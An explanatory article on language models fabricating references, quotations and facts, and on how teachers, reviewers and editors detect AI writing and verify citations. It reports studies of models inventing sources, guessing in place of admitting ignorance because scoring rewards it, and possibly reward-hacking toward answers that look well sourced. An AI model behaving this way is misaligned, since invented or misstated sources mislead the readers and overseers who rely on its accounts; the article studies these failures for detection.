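# Teachers, peer reviewers and editors as checkers of AI errors

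## What AI fabrications are and who came to check for them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent prose on almost any subject, but they mix in false statements, made-up quotations and invented sources. Computer scientists call these errors hallucinations, a term that covers everything from a wrong birthday to an invented clinical trial. The error that concerns schools and journals most directly is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students and researchers have submitted a great deal of text that language models wrote or helped to write. Teachers, peer reviewers (researchers who assess other researchers' manuscripts before publication) and editors are often the first people to read it carefully.

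In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author, so the team already knew the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered with a false title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and listed the dissertation as completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002.

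Each part of the answer is plausible. The author is a real computer scientist, Carnegie Mellon is a leading place to study machine learning, and the year is off by only one. Boosting and online algorithms are established topics in the field, and "Other Topics" is the sort of phrase a student uses to tie several loosely related papers into one thesis. A reader who knows the subject may find the title more convincing than a novice would, because everything in it fits. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the title as "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama gave it as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). A reader who saw all three answers would notice that they contradict each other, but a teacher or an editor sees only one.

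Many fabricated journal articles have a DOI, the permanent code that links a citation to its article online, and some of those DOIs lead to real pages. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, followed the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to nonexistent works and found that 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. In neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* describes fabricated references with plausible authors, recognizable journals and coherent volume and page numbers. Only a deliberate search across databases distinguished them from real ones.

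### Why a language model produces them

A model first learns to predict the next word by training on a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, centres its explanation on the fact that none of this text is labelled true or false. Spelling and the layout of references follow rules, which models learn almost perfectly. Who wrote what, and in which year, follows no rule, so a model must have met the fact often enough to retain it. If it hasn't, it can still fill in a plausible author and year.

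Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a special case of a more general result that, apart from small correction terms, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid. A model that cannot tell real titles from invented ones will therefore also write invented ones.

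Most scholarly works are like birthdays in this respect. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model could reproduce the details of papers with more than about 1,250 citations almost word for word, but pieced together plausible details for less-cited ones. Few papers are cited that often. A review's subject also matters, for the same reason. When Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews, 6% of the references on major depression were to works that don't exist, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for the less studied body dysmorphic disorder.

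A model could still decline to answer. OpenAI says models so often guess instead because developers tune them against tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. On one set of short factual questions, the company's older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so a ranking based only on right answers puts the older model first. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model, which declined to answer about half.

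Asking a model for sources can increase fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly downloadable models. Three were raw next-word predictors, and the rest had gone through post-training, which turns a predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the raw ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A raw model that Naboulsi added later did fabricate more when asked, and the difference over fifteen versions was 41.5 points. A separate condition that asked for a longer answer without citations showed that length alone did not account for the effect. One possible explanation is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, because checking the sources takes a lot of work and most training pipelines skip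 it. Naboulsi calls this possible but unproven, since a model that was only following instructions would behave the same way. Under either explanation, a teacher who requires at least ten academic sources is setting an assignment close to the condition under which these models fabricated most.

### The kinds of error

Fabricated references get the most attention partly because they are the easiest error to prove, since a search usually shows whether the work exists. But a reference that software cannot find in its databases may not be fabricated. It may contain a misprint, or cite an old book or local report that no database indexes.

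Other references point to real works but get details wrong, such as a missing coauthor, the wrong year or a DOI that leads elsewhere. GPT-4o cited 141 real works for Linardon and colleagues, and 64 of those citations had at least one such error. People make these mistakes too, and the mistakes often do little harm. They can be hard to distinguish from fabrications, because a model can attach a real author to a slightly altered title in the wrong journal. Someone then has to decide whether the reference misdescribes a real paper or describes one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi counts a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the details still lead to the same work, and as a fabrication if they identify a different one, but concedes that this is the part of the scheme most open to the charge of arbitrariness.

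An unsupported citation gives the correct details of a real work, but the work does not contain the claim or quotation attributed to it. The clearest example is an invented quotation attributed to a real book. Looking up the citation does not reveal the error, so a checker has to obtain the work and read the relevant part, which can take an afternoon for a book. Invented quotations can also appear without a source, as the words of a historical figure or an interviewee, which leaves the checker no obvious place to look.

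The last type of fabrication is a false claim in ordinary prose, with no citation. Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. A sentence with a wrong date looks no different from a correct one, so catching the error depends on what the reader happens to know.

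### How often current models fabricate references

The broadest recent test is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere. They cut one reference out of each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference with its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The researchers then searched for every title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed the near-matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find, 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

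Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated in 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and fabricated in 21.3% of the answers it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated in 13.0% of its responses. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of references correct in every detail, 54.6%.

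When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal and year more than 95% of the time, but the right author list in only 51.7% of cases. Typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also found author names to be the most error-prone field, whereas Linardon and colleagues found author lists the most reliable field and DOIs the least. Different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. Linardon's group accepted a work as real only if both title and authors closely matched, so a citation with invented coauthors could be counted as fabricated, while Topaz's group checked author lists only where the identifier worked.

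Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so the researchers could test whether the same context would produce the same fabrication again. It hardly ever did, and the new fabrications bore little resemblance to the published ones, so a blacklist of known fabrications would catch very little.

In March 2026, Naser's audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covered cheaper models and more fields. It collected 69,557 citations from ten mid-tier and smaller models on structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI, and scored each against three databases by title, authors and year. The reported failure rates ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A citation failed if it scored below 80 out of 100, and 58.3% of the failures scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up a sample of these on the web, and nearly all were real works.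 With a threshold of 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the pooled rate falls from about 42% to about 17%. These lower figures are closer to the share of cited works that do not exist, because the higher ones include many real papers with garbled details.

Naser's other comparisons fit the explanation that models guess when they have little memory to draw on. Requests for recent work failed more often than requests for foundational work, 74.1% against 55.0% on the strict measure. (Both exceed the pooled rate, presumably because that rate also includes prompts in which the model only had to choose from a supplied list of papers.) Of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three identical runs, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Newer models were not always better, since the failure rate fell steeply from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini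 but rose from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5. Naser also reports that no model offered a citation unprompted, but the instructions in that condition told the models not to cite anything, so this result proves little.

Neither audit let the models search the web, which many chatbots now do. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 existing papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct, and accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Models with search therefore still get details wrong. The experiment does not show how often they invent a work outright, because every paper in it was real. The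 rates from the two audits probably overstate the problem for someone who uses a strong chatbot with search on, but it is unclear by how much. The audits also cover no model released after May 2026.

Older fabrication rates are still cited but are now mainly of historical interest. The best known come from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short papers of the kind first-year American students write. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

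### Finding errors and finding the author

Whether a text is accurate and whether a language model wrote it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Software vendors have separate products for each. A reference checker looks up every cited work in scholarly databases and on the web. An AI-text detector estimates from the wording whether a model wrote the text, and it does not test whether the content is true. A student can use a model to polish an essay whose sources are all sound, and a student who writes without one can still misquote sources.

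In biomedicine, AI writing help appears to be far more common than fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of writing help from a language model. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by Topaz's group found a nonexistent source in about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of papers. Still, even if every paper with a nonexistent source had an AI-assisted author, only about one AI-assisted paper in 250 would contain a fabrication that the analysis could catch. A a perfect detector of AI writing would therefore flag nearly nine papers in ten and give an editor almost no help in finding the ones with fabricated references.

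The reverse inference, from a fabricated reference to a language model, is also unreliable, though less so. A fabricated reference is a reason to suspect a language model, but *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the same analysis did not establish where each fake came from. Some could have come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts, and others from deliberate manipulation. A fabricated reference does establish that the person who submitted the text cites something that does not exist, and a teacher or an editor can act on that without settling who or what wrote the sentence around it.

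### How the work came to these readers

Before 2022, hardly any teachers, reviewers or editors had to check whether a cited work existed. Teachers read essays to see what students had understood, sometimes using software that compared the essays with existing texts to detect copying. Reviewers, mostly unpaid, judged whether a study's methods were sound and its conclusions followed. Editors chose the reviewers and decided what to publish, and copy editors put the reference list into house style. Mistakes in references were already common, as Topaz and colleagues note from a 2015 review of medical journals. But invented references were rare enough that it was sensible to trust that cited works existed, since making up a convincing article took some effort and carried a serious risk. Language models removed that effort, and software that detects copying is of little use against invented references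 because an invented title matches no existing text.

Teachers, peer reviewers and editors took on this checking mainly because they receive the text after the author. Authors could check first and most easily, but many do not. Topaz and colleagues, for example, mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The next reader then has to check, usually without anyone having assigned the job. Jha and Atif (2026), in *GenAI has turned teachers into auditors*, describe this from two Australian universities. They write that university policies on AI are broad and cautious, and leave individual lecturers to work out what the rules mean for a given task. In their own courses, students had to submit a declaration of AI use with transcripts and a reflective comment, which gave the lecturer more to interpret for each of hundreds of submissions. Their account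 is testimony from two teachers rather than a survey, but it shows that even a measure meant to promote openness can add to the reader's work.

### Three rates

Any checker, human or software, misses some bad texts and flags some good ones, and judging one takes three numbers. The detection rate is the share of bad texts that the checker flags. The false positive rate is the share of good texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all the texts that are bad, which doesn't depend on the checker.

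Suppose an editor runs a reference checker over 2,770 manuscripts, and one in 277 contains a fabricated reference, as in the biomedical analysis. Ten manuscripts are then bad and 2,760 are good. Let the tool have a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, both invented for the example. It flags nine of the ten bad manuscripts and about 28 of the good ones. Of the 37 authors who receive a query, 28 have done nothing wrong. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

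b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

which here comes to about a quarter. In a pile where one text in five is bad, the same tool would be right in about 96% of its flags.

It also matters whether the false-flag rate is counted per reference or per manuscript. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of genuine references and its mistakes are independent, a manuscript with thirty genuine references has about a 26% chance of getting at least one false flag.

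## Judging a text by reading it

A marker working without software has the text, knowledge of the subject and sometimes knowledge of the student. These can lead the marker to suspect that something in the text is false or that a language model wrote it. The signs of each are mostly different.

### What a marker can notice

Markers can spot false claims most easily in their own field. A statistics lecturer who reads that a p-value is the probability that a hypothesis is true knows that this is wrong, and can take off marks without asking where the sentence came from. Students made this mistake long before chatbots existed, so it isn't evidence of AI use. Markers can only catch errors this way in subjects they know, and an essay on a topic the student chose may go well beyond those.

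An improbable source also suggests an error, though less strongly. A marker who knows the literature may never have come across the book, or may know the author for work on something else. Only a search can show whether the work exists. Familiarity can mislead here too, as the false titles of Kalai's dissertation showed.

When a text's style is unlike the student's earlier work, that is evidence only about who wrote it. One teacher interviewed in the school newspaper IHS Voice (*Can English Teachers Detect AI?*, 2026) compares students' writing with the level they reached in a standardised assessment. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) describes instructors who collect short unassisted paragraphs in class as a record of each student's voice. A mismatch could be due to a chatbot, a tutor, a parent or a week of extra work. A match does not rule out a chatbot, since chatbots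 can imitate a student's voice, as Education Week warned in *AI Can Mimic Students' Writing Styles* (2023). Teachers cannot make the comparison at all when marking is anonymous.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the University of Reading's psychology school told its markers in 2023 to watch for untaught content, answers that seemed too good to be true, and citations that did not fit their claims. Untaught content may come from a chatbot that never saw the lectures, but it may also come from a student who skipped them or read a different textbook. A citation that doesn't fit its claim is an error whoever wrote it, but a polished answer on untaught material may be entirely correct.

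AI writing is more polished on average. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three students of Korean literature gave to six school essays and 24 essays by four older models. The models averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and the pupils 53.44. Spelling and suitable register accounted for nearly half of the difference, and every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. But the gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high-school level, so polish may be a less reliable clue when students write better. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only two pupils' essays per level. Park and Han reject using such scores to accuse an individual student.

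### The University of Reading study

The best-known test of unaided marking took place in the University of Reading's exams in summer 2023. Scarfe's team used 33 fake student accounts to submit answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to five online psychology exams that students took at home. The team gave GPT-4 each question, asked for a certain length and for references to the literature, and submitted the answers unedited. The markers did not know about the study and had no AI-text detector in the marking system. They had the guidance described above, and most were well aware of ChatGPT.

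| Module | Format | Student submissions | AI submissions | AI submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Markers missed 59 of the 63 AI submissions (94%). A flag for any kind of poor practice counted as a detection, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI. On average, the AI submissions were graded just over half a degree class above the students' (a class spans about ten percentage points). Only 16% of student submissions scored above the median AI grade on their module. In the final-year module, the AI essays were graded near the bottom of the range, but there were only three of them.

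The 94% figure is based on what markers reported, and they may have noticed more than they reported. A marker with doubts but no proof, and many scripts left to read, could reasonably give a grade and move on. Markers also lacked one of the better clues, a reference list they could check. The exams did not require one, and the team removed any that GPT-4 produced, so a marker who met an unfamiliar surname and year had no title to look up. The study cannot give a false positive rate because nobody knows which of the 1,134 student submissions also came from a chatbot. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some did.

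### Tests in which readers know to look

Most other studies tell readers that some of the texts come from a model and ask them to identify which. In an early experiment described in UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, high-school teachers and students read pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Teachers told them apart about 70% of the time and students 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The *DEDICAITE* preprint mentions earlier studies in which medical and humanities scholars who were used to student writing were right about 70% of the time.

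*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could reliably identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays. The experienced teachers seemed to do somewhat better with good essays but failed with poor ones, apparently because they did not expect a model to write badly. In *ArguGPT* (2023), participants recognised 77.4% of human essays but only 51.9% of machine essays. They did worst with essays by GPT-2, an old and weak model, and tended to take them for the work of weak students.

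The newest overview, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, April 2026), reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Seventeen of them concluded that people could not reliably beat chance. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one of the studies, 60 master's students in education judged essays in the style of 17-year-olds and were right 49.9% of the time. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Twenty language instructors recognised machine translations only 28% of the time, much worse than guessing, which suggests that they shared a mistaken idea of what a machine translation looks like.

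Ramos judges readers somewhat more harshly than the review's data warrant. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged, so two raters who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as clearly better than chance. Most of the averages also hide differences between individuals. Still, readers averaged 58% across application statements, manuscripts and essays, which would be too low to be useful even with a different margin of error.

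University admissions staff did better in an experiment reported in September 2026 in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). The researchers gave five officers at an American public policy school 50 human and 50 AI essays from earlier applicants. All the essays answered the same question, and the two groups of applicants had similar backgrounds. One officer stopped after 60 essays, which left 460 ratings on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". In a random pair of one AI and one human essay, the AI essay had the rating closer to "very likely AI" about 70% of the time, with ties counted as half. Another officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so a commercial detector supplied the labels. These figures therefore measure agreement with that software.

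Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that five readers, as a group, could almost always tell AI articles from human ones. The readers, mostly editors and writers who used chatbots at least weekly, judged 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, the strongest models of the time. For some of the AI articles, the researchers had a model paraphrase the text or told it to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The readers' majority vote was right on 299 articles, and the one error was an AI article judged to be human. Four other readers, who did not use chatbots for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

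The expert readers explained each decision in a paragraph. They mentioned word choice in 53.1% of the explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, quotations in 22.3% and clarity in 19.5%. Typical clues were overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", examples in groups of three, and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The weaker readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and believed that humans make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when in fact they make more.

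Quotations are the only common clue that also bears on whether a text is true. The models had been asked to quote experts, and readers noticed that every expert sounded like the surrounding article. One reader also noticed the names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles. A reader who notices such things might catch an invented interviewee. Otherwise, the five readers identified AI writing almost entirely by its style. Russell's team did not study factual accuracy because it seemed to matter little to the readers' decisions. Someone can therefore be excellent at recognising AI prose and still miss its errors.

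### Why the results range from chance to near-perfect

Russell's team emphasises experience with models as the explanation, but frequent chatbot use isn't enough. One of the four weak readers used chatbots every day, though not for writing. The researchers also selected their five experts by performance. One came from a pilot study, and the other four came from ten recruits who all had experience of editing AI text. Five of the ten failed a short trial of especially hard articles, and a sixth failed the full set of 60. The near-perfect result is therefore an upper bound for carefully chosen people, as the researchers intended, and shouldn't be expected of every teacher who uses ChatGPT.

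Feedback probably improves people's ability to detect AI text more than using AI does. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the others. How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group. In *ArguGPT*, accuracy on machine essays rose from 47.9% to 55.8% after one round of labelled examples. Teachers get very little feedback of this kind from ordinary marking, because they never find out whether they were right about an essay they suspected but let pass, and they have no reason to ask about one they wrongly believe is human.

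Readers also do better when they know to look for AI. In a small experiment that Ramos includes, 21 women chatted by text with a partner. Those who knew that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Chats differ from essays because a suspicious person can ask a chat partner trick questions. But whether readers knew to look for AI also separates the Reading exams from nearly all the other tests, where readers had to give a verdict on every text and often knew that half were artificial.

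The effect of length is less clear. The Czech passages were about 100 words long, the admissions essays 250 to 500, and Russell's articles mostly 600 to 800, which fits the idea that more text makes the task easier. But Reading's markers flagged none of the 17 long AI essays, and in another study in the review, 20 surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts of about 2,500 words only 54% of the time. None of these studies varied length alone. A longer text probably helps a reader who already knows the signs, because it has more places for them to appear.

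People also find it easier to judge a text when they have another to compare it with. Milička's team cites an earlier study in which people were more accurate with pairs than with single texts. Readers of a pair know that exactly one text is artificial and only have to decide which is more suspicious. In a classroom, the comparison text would be an earlier essay by the same student. No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* concedes that its test used work by pupils the teachers didn't know, and that teachers might well notice a sudden change in a pupil they know. This is the best argument in the teachers' favour, but none of the blind tests described here examined it.

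Voting explains much of the remaining distance between Russell's panel and everybody else. If each of five readers wrongly flags a human text with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, a majority wrongly flags it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The experts individually flagged about 6% of the human articles, and for p = 0.06 the formula gives a 0.2% chance that a majority of five wrongly flags one. The weak readers' rate was p = 0.52, which gives 54%, so voting doesn't help people who can't do the task. The independence assumption was fairly realistic for the experts because they relied on different clues. One of them took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, so caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid detection. The other four outvoted this reader nearly every time, but a school that marks each essay once has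 no other readers to correct a mistake.

### "Teachers can just tell"

IHS Voice tested the common claim that teachers can recognise AI writing by giving three essays to three English teachers, and most of the teachers picked out the fully generated one. One of them called it the strongest mechanically, citing its cohesion, grammar and punctuation. Marina and colleagues quote a university teacher who recognised a generated essay because it was too perfect and had no anecdotes, humour or digressions. Teachers do recognise some generated essays, and they remember those cases. They have no similar memory of the generated essays they missed or the honest ones they wrongly suspected.

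| Readers | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading markers, not told of the test (Scarfe and colleagues) | 6% | unknown |
| Participants in *ArguGPT* | 52% | 23% |
| 63 lecturers (in Ramos) | 57% | 36% |
| Four non-experts (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% |
| Five experts, individually (Russell and colleagues) | 59–97% | 1–12% |
| The same five, by majority vote | 99% | 0% |

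If 20 of 100 essays were AI-written, readers like the 63 lecturers would flag about 11 of them and 29 of the 80 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the suspected students would be innocent. A single reader with the average rates of Russell's experts would flag about 17 of the AI essays and four or five of the honest ones. The panel made no false accusations in 150 human articles, but that result is consistent with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 2%. Professional journalists wrote those articles, and nobody knows whether the panel would do as well with students' essays or with the models of late 2026.

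The readers in these tests had to judge every text, whereas teachers can stay silent unless they are sure. That makes them more reliable only if confidence tracks accuracy, and in the UC San Diego experiment it did not. Czech readers who received no feedback were right less than half the time when they were most certain, while those who received feedback were right more often when they felt sure. Relying on confidence therefore makes sense for people who have tested themselves against known answers, which few teachers have had the chance to do.

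A reader who suspects AI use but says nothing may still mark the student down. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, by about 0.11 points for each step up the six-point suspicion scale. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background, separate quality scores from a language model, and whether the detector classed the essay as AI. Once suspicion was taken into account, the detector's verdict made no measurable difference to the rating. The experiment can't rule out that some officers became suspicious because an essay seemed weak to them. But the detector classed as human nearly a third of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, and the applicants who wrote them would have no occasion to object to a rating that came without an accusation.

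## Checking references by hand and by software

Suspicions about who wrote an essay are hard to confirm or rule out, but a reader can check a reference by looking for the cited work at the location given.

### The procedure by hand

*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how reporters at *Nature* checked references in suspicious papers. They tried the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the named journal's archive, stopping as soon as they found the cited work. A checker who also wants to know whether the work supports the text has to read it.

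A DOI proves that the work exists if it opens a page with the cited title and authors. Both need checking, because some DOIs on fabricated references open unrelated articles, as Linardon's group found, and a correct title doesn't guarantee correct authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) describes a reference with the title, conference and DOI of a real paper on AI and programming courses. The three listed authors are all prominent in the field, but none of them wrote that paper.

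A DOI that leads nowhere is much weaker evidence that a reference is fabricated. In the studies that Rao and Callison-Burch review, models citing real works got the title right most often and the DOI least often. People also mistype DOIs, and software can cut them short when copying text from a PDF. Dead web links are just as ambiguous, because pages disappear over time but models also invent addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search fabricated 3–13% of the addresses they gave.

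The checker next searches for the exact title. A publisher's page for the work, or the text itself, shows that it exists. Near-misses are common. *Hallucinated Citation Analysis* (Watson, 2025) found that most of the fabricated citations it examined in student work at the University of Mississippi were remixes of real authors, titles and publications. Naddaf and Quill give the example of "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", supposedly by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider, and their real papers share words with the invented title. A search finds several of those papers but not the cited one. At this point the reference is only unmatched, since the work might be real but missing from the web.

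A checker who doubts that a cited article exists can usually settle the question in the journal's archive. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, helped a colleague who could not find two articles cited in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. Waite opened the journal issues where they should have appeared and found different articles. A search for the rest of the list showed that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. When Retraction Watch asked the paper's author about the references, the author sent a replacement list of 21 sources, but the reporters could verify only four of them. A corrected list therefore needs the same check as the original.

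If a different article appears at the stated volume and pages, the reference is wrong as written. The error might be only a misprinted volume number, but if a title search also found nothing, this is about as close to proof of fabrication as a checker can get. If the archive is not online, or is in a language the checker cannot read, the reference stays unmatched.

### Quotations that are not in the source

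After finding the cited work, the checker can look in it for the quotation or claim. In the University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence*, a lecturer describes a tissue engineering assignment. Students received a simulation model with assumed values, such as how fast oxygen diffuses through a scaffold and how densely cells fill it. They had to find a credible source for each value and quote the passage that supported it. The great majority did this properly. Some of the others cited papers that did not seem to exist, and some cited real papers but gave quotations that were not in them.

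The lecturer could often spot a nonexistent paper fairly quickly, but found false quotations much harder to catch. The marker has to open the cited paper, search for the quoted words and, if they are missing, look for the same claim in other words. The search function may not work on a scanned page, and the university library may not have the paper. Checking also takes longer when a quotation is invented, because the marker has to go through the whole paper to be sure it isn't there.

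The marker could not rely on matching numbers, because biological values vary and a source could support an assumption without containing exactly the same figure. But the students had supplied quotations, so the marker had exact words to search for, whereas an ordinary essay usually provides only a paraphrase. The lecturer gives no counts or timings, but the assignment involved fewer than 20 references per student, and a thesis may have more than 100.

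Software can do part of this reading. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* mentions a test on 6,350 citations that misrepresented their sources. Checking was almost perfectly accurate when the source was freely accessible, but only 66–80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. Markers without a subscription also have difficulty checking paywalled sources.

People cite the wrong work too. The blogger Stephen Turner never copies a reference from an AI's text, but in December 2026 he admitted in *Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026) to citing a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne instead of the 2007 one.

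### How many references to check

*GhostCite* (2026) describes verifying all 30 to 50 references in a paper as an unrealistic demand on reviewers, and the Sydney lecturer suggests that markers check a sample. If a list has N references, k of them are fabricated and a reader checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one fabrication is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only genuine references. In a list of 50 with two fabrications, for example, a reader who checks five misses both with probability (45/50) × (44/49), or 81%, and so finds at least one 19% of the time.

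| References in the list | Fabricated | Checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 19% |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 36% |
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 76% |
| 30 | 18 | 3 | 95% |

Checking three references is enough to expose a list like the one in the urinary surgery paper, where 18 of 30 references were fabricated. A reader has to check 34 references in a list of 50 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of two fabrications. A clean sample is weak evidence that the rest of the list is sound. A list of 50 with 11 fabrications would pass a check of ten references about 6% of the time.

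Published papers with fabricated references mostly contain only a few. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked for nonexistent works in the references of nearly 18,000 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found 295 papers with at least one confirmed fabrication, and in about two thirds of these their software had flagged only one or two entries. The number of fabrications per paper is uncertain, because the software checked only certain kinds of reference and the researchers stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one case. But in a far larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that fabricated references were spread across many papers, with few in each.

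Checking a sample of references works for a teacher who wants to know whether a student invented a whole bibliography. It works much less well for a journal or conference that rejects papers over a single fabricated reference, because whether it catches an author then depends largely on which references the reader picks. Readers can improve the odds by choosing recent or little-known works, which models fabricate more often. For checking claims, which is slower, Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, advise examiners to start with the citations that support a dissertation's central claims. They recommend checking that every reference exists and that its details are correct, which is practical only with software.

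### How a reference checker works

The simplest reference checkers look up each entry in a few databases. The open-source tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a more elaborate checker, CiteTracer, in enough detail to show how it processes a reference.

CiteTracer first finds the reference list in a PDF and splits each entry into title, authors, journal, year, DOI and other fields. Journals format references differently, and entries run across columns and pages, so this step causes many errors. A parser with fixed rules got the author field right in 85.6% of entries. When a language model reread the same text, the figure rose to 98.2%.

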